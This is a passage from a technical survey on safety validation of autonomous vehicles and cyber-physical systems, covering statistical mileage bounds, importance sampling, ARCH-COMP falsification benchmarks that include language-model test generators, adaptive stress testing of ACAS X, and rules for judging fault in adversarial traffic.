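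This quickly becomes impractical with more inputs. The transmission example had ten numbers, so testing ten levels of each would take 10<sup>10</sup> (10 billion) runs, or about 317 years at one second per run. Ten levels may also be too coarse, because the possible changes add up. If each input can lower the score by 2.5 between grid points, all ten together can lower it by 25. Halving the spacing multiplies the number of runs by about a thousand.

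The value of *L* has to come from physics or from an analysis of the system. Testing alone cannot establish it, because the results would not show a sudden drop between two tested points. Many autonomous systems change their behaviour abruptly. A planner might swerve left for a pedestrian at one position and right for a pedestrian a centimetre away, in which case no useful *L* exists. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) reviewed 86 papers in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, and they accept exhaustive search as a guarantee of full coverage only when the set of scenarios is fully discrete and reasonably small.

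### Pairs of conditions

Suppose engineers describe a scenario by ten parameters, such as weather and road type, with four possible values each. That gives 4<sup>10</sup> = 1,048,576 scenarios. *Combinatorial testing* reduces the number of runs needed by covering every combination of values for only a few parameters at a time. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, which makes 720 value pairs. Since a single run covers 45 of them, a few dozen well-chosen runs can cover all 720.

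Covering all pairs of values takes far fewer tests than covering every combination. If a fault appears whenever two particular values occur together, such as darkness and a wet road, a campaign that covers all pairs has triggered it. Relying on pairs alone assumes that no fault needs more than two conditions.

The suite can still miss a fault that needs three conditions, such as a car that fails only in darkness, on a wet road, with a cyclist approaching from the left. The ten parameters have 7,680 combinations of three values, and one run covers 120 of these, so a suite of 30 runs covers at most 3,600, less than half. Zhang, Tao and colleagues illustrate combinatorial testing with a pedestrian crossing in the evening, an ordinary example where the danger already depends on three conditions: the car's speed, the visibility and the distance to the pedestrian. A tester can instead cover all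 triples, which takes at least 64 runs, but that suite can still miss faults that need four conditions.

The method also requires a list of separate values. If the listed distances are 10, 20, 30 and 40 metres, a fault between 21 and 24 metres won't appear in any run. Zhang, Tao and colleagues describe a workaround by Tuncali and colleagues, who combined the discrete parameters systematically and then used simulated annealing on the continuous ones for each combination. This is likely to find more faults, but if it finds none, the tester again has the null result of a guided search, which doesn't guarantee that the skipped distances are free of faults.

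### Random tests and the 275 million miles

None of these assumptions suits a whole car in traffic, so safety arguments for cars usually rely on statistics. Testers draw runs independently from the *operational distribution*, meaning that each situation turns up as often as it does in real use. If each run fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* runs all pass is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper bound on *p*:

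$$p_{95} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 clean runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is about 0.003, or one failure in 334 runs. The 95% describes the method. If the true failure probability were above the bound, fewer than 5 in 100 such campaigns would come out clean. It is not the probability that this particular car meets the bound.

The classic application is *Driving to Safety* (2016), which Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock wrote for RAND, an American research organisation. They compared driverless cars with human drivers, who cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. With each mile as a separate draw, the number of miles without a death that would show a rate no higher than this, at 95% confidence, is

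$$\frac{\ln 20}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million}$$

which is the figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports from their study. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years. At the time, the most that any developer had logged was about 1.3 million miles, according to a statement by Paddock in Fortune (2016). She added that even 10 million would not support statistical conclusions. By the formula above, 10 million miles without a death would show only that the rate is below 30 per 100 million miles, some 27 times the human rate. Driverless fleets have driven much further since then.

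The test is also strict. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 5% chance of none. A fleet ten times safer would still have at least one death, and so fail, about a quarter of the time.

The blog Driverless Future objected that Kalra and Paddock should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths. This makes sense, because two deaths in the same crash are not independent failures, but it changes the figure only slightly, to 291 million miles. Lowering the confidence level to 50% reduces it to 67 million.

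*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises the much larger estimates of the miles needed to show that driverless cars are *better* than human drivers. RAND's estimate was 5 billion miles for a 20% improvement, Volvo's was 5 billion for 50%, and that of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, was 30 billion for 99.9%. All three models use the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes, and the paper proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes. This probably doesn't matter much for RAND's figure, because a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would cause about 44 deaths in 5 billion miles, enough for the bell curve to be a reasonable approximation. The 275-million-mile figure comes from the binomial formula, so the criticism doesn't affect it.

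The assumptions behind all these counts seem a bigger problem. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk for assisted and automated driving* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists them for the worked example in ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that arise even when no component has broken. Failures must occur one at a time, independently, and at a constant rate per mile. A software update or a move to a new city can change the rate. A car that brakes for no reason at one bridge may do so every time it passes, and those failures are not independent. Betschinske and colleagues also compared the known ways of reducing road testing. They found gaps or other serious shortcomings in every one, and concluded that none could fully replace road testing.

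### What driving adds to earlier confidence

The calculation of 275 million miles assumes that nothing is known about the car except its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a message to a mailing list on system safety, a researcher calls this unrealistic because any developer would take precautions that justify some confidence in the car in advance. The researcher and colleagues therefore ask how much the driving adds to that confidence.

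Bayesian statistics can answer this, but it normally requires a *prior*, a probability for every possible failure rate before the test, and nobody can honestly supply one. A *conservative Bayesian bound* needs much less. Suppose the engineers will commit to a single statement, that with probability θ the failure rate is at most ε. The method considers every prior that agrees with this statement and uses the least favourable. After *n* miles without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most some required value *b*, higher than ε, is then at least

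$$\frac{\theta\, e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta\, e^{-\varepsilon n} + (1-\theta)\, e^{-bn}}$$

In the least favourable prior, a good car has a rate of exactly ε, which just meets the promise, and a bad car has a rate slightly above *b*, which just makes it too dangerous. Of all bad cars, one with that rate is the most likely to pass the test without a failure.

Suppose the engineers are 90% sure that their car is at least ten times safer than human drivers, and they want 95% confidence that it is at least as safe. The formula gives about 76 million miles without a death, far fewer than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. If the engineers are only 50% sure at the start, it gives 300 million, so a conservative Bayesian calculation can also require more driving than Kalra and Paddock's. If they are 90% sure only that the car is as safe as human drivers, with nothing to suggest that it is safer, ε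 equals *b*. The guaranteed confidence then stays at 90%, because no amount of driving without a death can rule out a rate very slightly above the limit.

The result therefore depends heavily on the initial statement, which a company has an obvious interest in making optimistic. The message also says that the usual assumption of unchanging conditions is "normally wrong", but that the calculation is still a useful check on overconfidence, because a safety claim that would fail even if nothing changed is certainly too strong. Later work mentioned in the same discussion takes some changes into account.

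### Why adversarial tests need weights

A team that has run 1,000 adversarial tests without a failure can't apply the 3/*n* bound to the failure rate on the road, because its tests are neither independent of one another nor typical of real use. If the light turned yellow in every test when the car was 20 to 25 metres from the line, the results would be good evidence about how the car handles a yellow light at that distance, but almost no evidence about how it handles roundabouts.

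*Importance sampling* can correct for untypical tests if the tester knows how they differ from real use. Testers draw situations independently from a distribution *q* that favours dangerous ones, and give each run a weight, which is its probability in real use, *P*, divided by its probability in the test, *q*. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the number of runs:

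$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,:\,\text{run } i \text{ fails}} \frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Suppose a car always fails in one kind of situation, which makes up 0.0001 of real driving. There is a 90% chance that 1,000 ordinary random tests never include that situation. If testers instead devote half of the 1,000 tests to it, all 500 of those tests fail. Each failure is weighted by the situation's share of real driving divided by its share of the tests, which is 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. The weights add up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.0001, the correct failure rate.

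But suppose the car also fails in a second situation, which is ten times as common and which the test distribution never includes. The true failure rate is now 0.0011, but the estimate is still about 0.0001, because a situation that never occurs in a test adds nothing to the sum. The estimate also looks precise. The usual 95% interval, roughly 0.000094 to 0.000106, is very narrow, yet it excludes the true value.

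In principle, the average weight of all the runs, including those that passed, can reveal this omission, because it should be 1 if the test distribution leaves nothing out. In the example it is 0.999, and the missing 0.001 is the probability of the second situation. But nobody would notice so small a shortfall with 1,000 runs drawn at random, because the average varies by about 0.03 through chance alone.

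The weights also affect what can be concluded when no run fails. The situations that would cause failure can then make up at most about 3/*n* of the *test* distribution, and multiplying this by the largest possible weight gives a bound for real use. In the example with one dangerous situation, everything else gets the other half of the tests and has a weight of about 2. If all 1,000 runs had passed, the bound would have been 0.003 × 0.0002 for the suspicious situation, but 0.006 for driving as a whole. That is twice the bound from ordinary random tests, because the testers used half their runs on a rare situation that turned out to be harmless. For a situation that the tests cannot include, the weight is infinite and there is no bound.

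### A large speed-up and its conditions

The best-known use of this approach for driverless cars is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023, in *Nature*), which surrounds the car under test with simulated traffic. The other vehicles usually behave as they do in recordings of human driving. At selected moments, a neural network makes one of them do something dangerous, such as cutting in, with a probability it has learned. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) had already shown that a few such changes to natural traffic could reduce the required test mileage.

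Each manoeuvre contributes to the weight of the run. If drivers cut in at such a moment with probability 0.0001 and the network makes them do so with probability 0.1, the weight shrinks by a factor of 1,000. (The numbers are illustrative.)

Training the network is difficult because almost nothing dangerous happens in normal traffic. In one experiment, the network controlled the eight nearest vehicles, each with 33 possible actions every tenth of a second, which makes 1.4 trillion combinations at each step. *Dense* reinforcement learning discards the moments when no crash is near, links up the remaining ones, and trains the network only on those. In that experiment, it removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network learned to cause crashes with this method but made no progress with ordinary reinforcement learning on the full data.

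On a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed in about one run in 310 with the trained traffic. After weighting, the crash rate agreed with the rate in natural simulated traffic, about one run in 6.3 million. To estimate the rate to within 30%, the method needed 91,000 runs on average, against 190 million in natural traffic, a speed-up of about 2,100. For full trips of 25 kilometres, the speed-up was 940. Feng, Sun and colleagues also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks, and reached the same precision after 156 runs on one and 117 on the other. They put the speed-up there at around 100,000, but this figure has to rest on a calculation of the number of comparison runs needed, because nobody could drive 20 million or more on a track.

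The simulated comparison is better evidence because it included 234 million runs in natural traffic. But those runs produced only about 37 crashes, so the results agree only roughly for rare types of crash.

Feng, Sun and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they equal the crash rate in their simulation of natural traffic. This requires every situation that could lead to a crash to have some chance of occurring in the tests, but in practice that is not always enough. In one variant, the network learned from traffic that it controlled itself. The crash rate rose during training, which looked like progress, but the resulting tests underestimated the car's true crash rate. The final method keeps the training traffic fixed.

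A crash that starts at a moment the method classifies as harmless would occur in the tests only about as often as in natural traffic. If a car sometimes veers off an empty road, 156 runs would almost certainly not show it.

The simulation must also reproduce natural traffic accurately. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023), from the same group, calls statistical realism in simulation a long-standing problem, particularly for rare, dangerous events, which matter most here. The *Nature* study varies the other vehicles and the shape of the road but not the weather, so its crash rates cannot include crashes caused by fog.

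### Three meanings of coverage

Teams often report a null result together with a coverage figure, as in "we covered 95% of the scenarios and found no violation". Zhang, Tao and colleagues distinguish three things that such a figure could measure:

- how much of a given space of scenarios the tests explored;
- what share of the critical scenarios in that space, the ones that could lead to harm, the tests found;
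- what share of the system's weaknesses the tests revealed, along with the conditions that trigger them, anywhere in its operational design domain.

Exploration of the space is the easiest to measure, for example by the number of samples or the share of value pairs tested. To know the share of critical scenarios or weaknesses found, a tester would need to know how many exist, which is usually what the tester is running the campaign to find out. Yet the weaknesses matter most for safety, because they are what engineers have to fix.

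A campaign can cover nearly all of the parameter space and still miss many weaknesses. Suppose a team tests the yellow-light scenario on a fine grid, using every combination of its four inputs, such as speed and distance from the line, and the car always passes. If the car drives through red lights when low sun blinds its camera, the team will miss that weakness and could still report 100% coverage, because none of the four inputs describes the sun. As Zhang, Tao and colleagues describe it, engineers first put a situation into words, and some of the factors that influence it get lost when they turn the description into parameters. Sometimes a factor is included but modelled too simply, as when every other vehicle in the simulation keeps a constant speed.

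A team can also run a scenario that should reveal a violation and fail to detect it. If the score measures only the time until the car would hit something ahead, a near miss from the side looks safe. If the simulated car brakes better on a wet road than the real one, it may stop comfortably where the real car would crash. Both scenarios still count towards coverage of the scenario space.

Even a search that finds many critical scenarios may reveal few faults. A thousand collisions could all come from one late-braking fault, so some search methods reward scenarios that differ from those already found. These methods assume that scenarios far apart in the scenario space tend to have different causes. Among the 86 papers, Zhang, Tao and colleagues found no explicit measure of how many weaknesses and triggers a method had covered. They suggest combining scenario searches with traditional safety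 analysis, in which engineers examine how each component could go wrong and how that would affect the car. An engineer analysing the camera this way will probably think of low sun, even if the simulator has no setting for it.

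## Benchmark experiments against formal specifications

When a search on a real car finds no violation of a requirement, there may be none, or the search may have missed one. If some tool has already found a violation on a benchmark, any later search for it that finds none is known to have missed one.

The main benchmark for falsification comes from ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for programs that test or verify models of cyber-physical systems. Its falsification category has run since 2017.

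### Models and rules

Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*, describe the models, which include:

- the automatic transmission, with ten requirements on speed, engine speed and gears;
- five *chasing cars*, where the tester drives the first car, a fixed algorithm drives the other four, and the requirements concern the gaps between them;
- an F-16 fighter with automatic ground-collision avoidance, where the tester chooses the starting roll, pitch and yaw, and the aircraft must not hit the ground for 15 seconds;
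- a neural network that controls a levitating magnet, which must settle near its target position after the tester moves the target;
- a steam condenser under the control of another neural network, which must keep the pressure between 87 and 87.5 from the 30th second to the 35th.

Most of the tools make random choices, so each team runs its tool ten times on each requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per run. The teams use their own computers and submit the inputs they found. An organiser then uses a separate program to check that these inputs violate the requirement. This check has rejected some results. For example, FalCAuN evaluates signals only at separate points in time, so the checker did not confirm some of its violations when it evaluated the whole signal.

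A tool's *falsification rate* is the number of runs, out of ten, in which it found a violation. The report also gives the mean number of simulations over only the successful runs, which can make an unreliable tool look fast. On one transmission requirement, ARIsTEO's successful runs took 24.4 simulations on average, against 74.4 for random sampling, but ARIsTEO found a violation in only five runs, while random sampling found one in all ten.

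The competition has two input formats. In the free format, teams choose the shape of the input signals, within reason. In the step format, each input stays constant for a fixed time and then jumps. The throttle, for example, can change at most every five seconds. The results below are for the free format unless stated otherwise.

### A language model against the 2025 tools

In September 2026, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared LLM-Falsifier with the 2025 results on 21 of the competition's requirements. Their main experiment used OpenAI's gpt-5-mini. To save money, they stopped each run after 100 simulations instead of 1,500. They ranked tools by falsification rate and broke ties by the mean number of simulations.

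LLM-Falsifier came first on 14 requirements, including two ties with FReaK. On six of them, it found a violation in the first simulation of all ten runs. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues call this nearly impossible for a purely numerical method, which has no information before its first simulation. However, FReaK also needed a mean of only 1.0 simulations on the F-16.

FReaK was usually slower than LLM-Falsifier but more reliable. It found a violation of each of the 21 requirements in every run, while LLM-Falsifier found none for four requirements and failed in some runs on two more. LLM-Falsifier's lower simulation cap may explain part of this difference. FReaK needed more than 100 simulations on average for three requirements, so it would probably have missed some violations under the same cap.

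The table shows five of the requirements, with the number of successful runs out of ten and the mean number of simulations in those runs.

| Requirement | Random sampling | FReaK | LLM-Falsifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at most 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 10 (4.8) | 10 (1.0) |
| All gaps between chasing cars above 7.5 | 7 (338.1) | 10 (110.5) | 10 (9.0) |
| Stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it | 1 (923) | 10 (8.7) | 0 |
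| Magnet settles near its target | 10 (38.6) | 10 (2.0) | 1 (97) |
| Steam pressure between 87 and 87.5 | not tested | 10 (45.1) | 0 |

### What the names contribute

A second experiment, with the smaller gpt-5-nano, measured how each kind of information in the prompt affected the results. On the speed limit of 120, including names and the formula cut the mean number of simulations from 25.2 to 1.4. Adding past output values and the moment that determined each score reduced it only to 1.2.

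Names helped less with the requirement that limits the car's speed in the first 4 seconds if the engine stays at or below 3,000 rpm. The mean fell from 42.6 to 33.9 with names and the formula, to 15.3 with output values, and to 9.7 with the critical moment. This may be because breaking the requirement takes a moderate amount of throttle, which the model has to find by trial.

On one chasing-cars requirement, the model did worse when given the input names and the formula. Only five of ten runs succeeded, after 59 simulations on average, whereas all ten succeeded with unnamed inputs, after an average of 12. The formula nests several time windows, and the model may have misinterpreted what would violate it.

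The first-try successes don't always depend on names either. On one of the magnet requirements, gpt-5-nano found a violation in the first simulation of every run even when the prompt gave only numbered inputs and their ranges. Perhaps language models tend to start with round numbers or the ends of a range, and this requirement fails there. A program that tried such values first would be a useful comparison, but the experiment doesn't include one.

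### Violations that some tools miss

The competition labels the first-gear requirement AT51. Random sampling found a violation in only one of ten runs, so its mean of 923 simulations describes that run alone. Counting the nine failed runs of 1,500 simulations each, random sampling used 14,423 simulations to find one violation. At that rate, a run of 100 random simulations would succeed less than 1% of the time. LLM-Falsifier's zero successes are therefore no evidence that it searches worse than random sampling on this requirement. It does compare badly with FReaK, which needed about nine simulations.

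The same requirement is easy to break in the step format, where random sampling succeeded in all ten runs after 20.5 simulations on average. The gearbox and formula are the same, but violations occur roughly 700 times as often, presumably because sudden throttle changes make the gearbox shift back and forth. Input shape can therefore matter more than search method, and it may explain some of the differences between tools in the free format. ForeSee, for example, used step inputs there and needed 15 simulations. FReaK seems to have used smooth curves, as LLM-Falsifier does, though perhaps with a different number of control points.

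Ten runs are also too few to show that a tool cannot find a violation. A tool that succeeds in a quarter of its runs has about a 6% chance of failing ten times in a row. On another gear requirement, gpt-5-mini found no violation in ten runs, while the open-source gpt-oss-20b found one once, after four simulations.

The limit of 100 simulations does not explain LLM-Falsifier's result for the magnet. If random sampling needs 38.6 simulations on average, it should succeed within that limit in about nine runs in ten. LLM-Falsifier succeeded in one run in ten, perhaps because the input names gave it little help. The model cannot work out which sequence of targets will stop the magnet from settling just from knowing that an input is a target position.

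The steam condenser was the most difficult of these for tools other than FReaK. Its single input can vary only between 3.99 and 4.01. In 2025, FReaK found a violation in all ten runs, after a mean of 45.1 simulations and a median of 29. Every other tool with a reported result found nothing, even with 1,500 simulations per run. ATheNA failed even though its team had studied the model and told the program to make the steam flow vary as much as possible in the last few seconds. LLM-Falsifier also failed in all ten runs, though with the smaller budget. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues list random sampling as another failure, but according to Khandait and colleagues it was not assessed on this requirement in the free format.

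FReaK did not enter the 2026 competition. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues report in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (2026) that no tool broke the steam condenser's requirement that year, although the benchmark had not changed. The 2025 results show that the controller can let the pressure go outside its limits, but someone who saw only the 2026 results might conclude that it cannot.

A null result therefore depends as much on the search tool as on the system. Knowing whether the same tool finds violations in similar systems that are known to have them helps to interpret the result, and some testers plant faults on purpose for this reason. Even this is only a rough guide, since LLM-Falsifier did very well on the chasing cars benchmark and badly on the magnet benchmark.

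### A language model with the full budget

GLLMPro, another tool in the 2026 competition that gets inputs from a language model, uses OpenAI's gpt-5. It had the full 1,500 simulations but was entered only in the step format, so it does not repeat the LLM-Falsifier experiment with a larger budget.

GLLMPro's results were similarly uneven. It broke the speed limit of 120 in the first simulation every time, whereas random sampling never did. On the magnet with a looser tolerance, it succeeded in all ten runs, while no other tool with a reported result succeeded in more than five. On AT51 it always succeeded but took an average of 36.4 simulations, compared with 20.5 for random sampling. On the chasing-cars requirement where names had worsened gpt-5-nano's results, GLLMPro succeeded in seven runs, after 250.9 simulations on average, while random sampling succeeded in all ten, after 37.4. Each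 run allowed 1,500 simulations, so a small budget cannot explain GLLMPro's weaker result.

### A bound of zero

The competition also invites entrants to estimate how much of the input space violates a requirement, which would be especially useful when a search finds no violation. Only one method, Part-X, has done this. It divides the input space into regions, fits statistical models to the scores, and calculates a 95% upper confidence bound on the share of inputs that cause a violation.

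Part-X found no violation for AT51, the steam condenser, the F-16 and one of the chasing-cars requirements, and Khandait and colleagues list its upper bound for each as zero. FReaK found violations of all four in every run, and needed only one simulation for the F-16. For another chasing-cars requirement, the bound is also listed as zero, even though Part-X found violations in nine of its ten runs.

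Khandait and colleagues do not analyse these figures in depth. A likely explanation is that the bound relies on the fitted models, so it would miss violations confined to a narrow region that the models smooth over. The zero-failure bound for random tests does not have this problem, because it never reaches zero. After 2,000 random runs without a violation, it would still allow for violations on about 0.15% of inputs.

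### What the benchmark leaves out

All 21 requirements in the LLM-Falsifier comparison have known violations. This makes it possible to count misses, but the results don't show how a tool behaves on a correct system or when a tester should stop searching. SB2, one of the competition's synthetic models, is closer to the usual situation because it is unclear whether a violation exists. No tool found a violation of its requirement in 2025 or 2026.

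The teams also know the models well, and Khandait and colleagues note that some tools need tuning for each experiment. ATheNA's guidance for AT51 includes target values of 35%, 0% and 50% for the first three throttle settings. A team testing a new car wouldn't have that kind of information, so it should probably expect more misses than the competition's results suggest.

The benchmark supplies the specifications, and nobody disputes them. A pressure of 87.6 violates the steam condenser's requirement, and testers don't need to ask whether an exception applies or whether 87.5 was the right limit. The competition does not test the work of deciding what a term such as *canStop* means, which was most of the difficulty in the yellow-light example.

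The models are also small. The transmission has two inputs and three outputs, the F-16 search covers three starting angles, and the main models are simulated for 10 to 100 seconds. None includes a camera or a pedestrian. A car's full driving software has far more inputs and each simulation takes longer, so a method that needs 200 simulations on these models may need too many to be practical on that software.

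One response is to shrink the larger system. Sayom and Garcia (2025), in *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles*, use the example of a drone that must release a parachute within a set time if its battery runs low in flight. A fault in the control logic blocks the parachute outside a certain range of altitudes. Sayom and Garcia reduce the drone's modes, which include take-off and landing, to flying to a point and descending by parachute. They keep only the battery level and the altitude as variables, and search this smaller model for violations. They check the reduction by comparing the smaller model's verdicts with the full system's on the same configurations.

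Simulating the reduced model takes less computation, but someone has to decide which parts of the drone matter before the search begins. Sayom and Garcia knew about the fault beforehand. If the parachute had also failed at high horizontal speed, the reduced model could not have shown that failure because it leaves out horizontal speed.

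## Simulation experiments against functional requirements

Engineers also run adversarial searches on systems much larger than the benchmark models, such as Baidu's Apollo driving software with its cameras and radar, or an aircraft's collision-avoidance equipment. The requirements are functional and mostly easy to state: avoid collisions, stay in the lane, keep a minimum distance from other aircraft, reach the destination in time. Scoring a run is fairly simple because a simulator can measure all of these. Interpreting a crash is harder, because a search that controls the other traffic can nearly always cause one, and engineers then have to work out whether it is evidence of a fault in the system.

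### Searching for failures that are likely

An oncoming car can always swerve into our lane at the last moment. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, use this example to argue that a search should prefer probable failures. Their method trains an adversary to find the most likely way for a run to end in failure, given a model of how the surroundings usually behave:

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}}\ \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t)\quad \text{subject to}\quad s_T \in E$$

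Here *s<sub>t</sub>* is the state of the simulation at step *t*, and *x<sub>t</sub>* is a disturbance, which can be anything random in the surroundings, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's next step. The model gives each disturbance a probability *p*, and the run must end in the set of failures *E* at step *T*. Adaptive stress testing treats all failures as equally bad and searches for the most likely one, whereas ordinary falsification searches for the lowest robustness value.

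Suppose two sequences of ten disturbances both end in a crash. In one, nine disturbances have a probability of 0.5 and the tenth, a violent swerve, has a probability of 0.0001. In the other, all ten are mildly unusual, with a probability of 0.3 each. Multiplying the probabilities shows that the second sequence is about 30 times as likely, so the method ranks it higher.

The adversary learns by reinforcement learning, from this reward:

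$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without failure} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

The miss distance *d* measures how close the run came to a failure. The logarithms turn the product of probabilities into a sum, which suits a learner that adds up rewards. The bonus *R<sub>E</sub>* has to be large, because without it the adversary could score higher by avoiding a crash. Ten disturbances with probability 0.5 each lower the score by 6.9, so an uneventful run that misses by 2 metres scores −8.9. The likelier of the two crashes above scores −12.0 without the bonus. A bonus of 100 puts the crash ahead of the uneventful run.

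The search returns a likely failure, but no failure rate. A system with one fairly likely way to fail may be safer than a system with thousands of unlikely ones, because the unlikely ones can have a higher total probability. The ranking also depends on the model. If the model understates how often pilots respond late, the search will underestimate the likelihood of failures that start with a late response.

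### Near misses between aircraft

Lee and colleagues developed the method on ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid each other when their aircraft get too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace an older system, TCAS, which has performed very well but would give many more unnecessary alerts as air traffic grows. Lee and colleagues were members of the validation team and tested prototypes in simulated encounters. They looked for near mid-air collisions, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two aircraft passing within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

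The prototype was a compiled program whose internal state the adversary could neither read nor reset to an earlier moment. The adversary instead chose *seeds*, the numbers that start the simulator's random-number generator, and the generator drew the disturbances. The same seeds always produce the same encounter, so the search can return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds that led there.

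Seeds have no useful order, since seed 41 may produce a calm encounter and seed 42 a dangerous one. Changing a seed slightly is therefore no better than picking a new one, so the method uses a tree search with seeds as the branches. Seeds picked at random also produce disturbances at the rates set in the model, which helps a search for likely failures.

Lee and colleagues simulated encounters between two aircraft and between three, and also compared ACAS X with TCAS. For the comparison, they simulated both systems in parallel and rewarded the adversary when ACAS X had a near collision and TCAS did not. They reported the results to the ACAS X developers, who could use them to improve the design and assess the risk. Encounters that only ACAS X fails are useful for debugging, but they don't show that TCAS is safer overall. The search targeted only these encounters, and it could find them even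 if ACAS X prevented far more collisions than it allowed.

### Adversaries that can be reused

A sequence of disturbances that breaks one version of a system may be harmless to the next. *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents* (Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a chase on a grid. A pursuer traps its target in a corner by moving three squares up and two to the left. If the target starts elsewhere, or can move two squares at a time, the same five moves will probably fail. Qin and colleagues therefore train a pursuer that reacts to the target. Developers could run such an adversary after each small change to their software, when there is no time to search for a new sequence of disturbances.

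In a later paper, Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems using Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to simulated driving. The adversary drives another car and has to obey rules written in signal temporal logic. It earns a reward for making the tested car fail only if it keeps all its own rules. They ran three main experiments:

- The adversary drives ahead of a car with adaptive cruise control, which must not get too close. The adversary has to keep moving and stay within the speed limit. It succeeded in about 55% of runs.
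- The adversary merges into the tested car's lane and has to be ahead of it when it does so. Collisions occurred in 71% of runs after 106 training runs, and in 76% after 371.
- The adversary leads the tested car towards a yellow light that turns red after two seconds, and may not run the red light itself. In about 64% of runs, after 247 training runs, it made the tested car run the light. In the example they show, the adversary cleared the junction on yellow, while the car behind braked too late and was still in the junction when the light changed.

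The tested cars had simple hand-written controllers, so these rates indicate little about commercial driving software.

The evidence that a trained adversary can be reused is more limited. In the cruise-control experiment, Qin and colleagues stopped training the adversary and tested it from new starting speeds and distances. It succeeded from 97% of the 1,225 starts whose learned values were almost the same as that of a known failing start. Allowing larger differences in value raised the number of starts from 1,633 to 3,571, but successes stayed at 1,565. The adversary therefore seems to work from starts with values close to that of the known failing one, but hardly at all from others.

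Qin and colleagues changed the system under test only in the grid experiments. A pursuer trained against a target that moved two squares at a time caught it from 68% of starts. Without further training, it succeeded from 73% when the target moved three or four squares at a time. On a 10 × 10 grid instead of the original 4 × 4, it succeeded from only 9%, but a random pursuer succeeded from just 0.3%. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a violation remains after any change that alters the measured quantities by less than the violation's margin. For example, if a car came half a metre too close, a software update that moves it by 20 centimetres would not remove the violation. The experiments do not test whether real updates to driving software are usually that small.

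### Crashes that no driver could avoid

The main objection to adversarial traffic is that it causes crashes that are not the tested car's fault. *DYNNPC* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study in which a search generated 1,109 violations in 240 hours, all of which manual diagnosis traced to the other vehicles. Typically, another car rear-ends the tested car while it is stationary, swerves in just ahead of it, or runs a red light at high speed. These violations give engineers nothing to repair. Qin and colleagues mention the extreme case of a lead car that may reverse on a motorway, which no cruise control could handle.

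Guided searches find such crashes quickly, so the number of violations may mostly measure how badly the other vehicles drive.

However, real drivers do run red lights, and a good driver sometimes avoids colliding with them. Lu and colleagues accept that driving software should behave safely around drivers who break the rules, unless those drivers behave in a physically impossible or completely unreasonable way. Testers therefore need a way to separate fair tests from unfair ones.

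Adaptive stress testing favors likely failures, which removes many absurd scenarios, but a likely crash can still be unavoidable. For example, cars waiting at traffic lights get hit from behind, and the driver in front can rarely do much about it.

*Limits on the adversary* are more direct, and Qin et al. and Lu et al. both use them. Loose limits allow the absurd crashes again, while strict ones hide real weaknesses. For example, if every other simulated vehicle stops at red lights, no test can reveal whether the tested car would brake for one that runs the light.

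*Formal rules of responsibility* try to define the limit. The best known are called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, and come from engineers at Mobileye. Qin and colleagues ranked their adversary's rules by priority with these in mind, and they describe a version of adaptive stress testing that builds some of them into the reward. One rule sets the distance that a car has to keep from the car ahead:

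$$d_{\min} = v_r\tau + \tfrac12 a\tau^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\tau)^2}{2b_{\text{rear}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\text{front}}}$$

The rear car travels at *v<sub>r</sub>* and the front car at *v<sub>f</sub>*. The formula covers the worst case, in which the front car brakes at *b*<sub>front</sub> and the rear car accelerates at *a* for its whole reaction time *τ* before braking at *b*<sub>rear</sub>. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero. A rear car that keeps this distance and starts braking at *b*<sub>rear</sub> within its reaction time will not hit the car ahead.

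In one of the failing starts in the cruise-control experiment, the braking figure chosen for the rear car largely determines whether it is to blame for a collision. Both cars travel at 12, presumably in metres per second, with 15 metres between their front bumpers, which leaves a gap of about 10.5 metres. Assume that the rear car reacts in half a second and may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, and that the front car can brake at 8. If the rear car's guaranteed braking is only 4, the rule requires a gap of 18.4 metres. The tester has then put the rear car in a dangerous position before the run begins, so a collision is weak evidence against it. If its guaranteed braking is 8, the rule requires only 7.8 metres, and the rear car is at fault for a collision.

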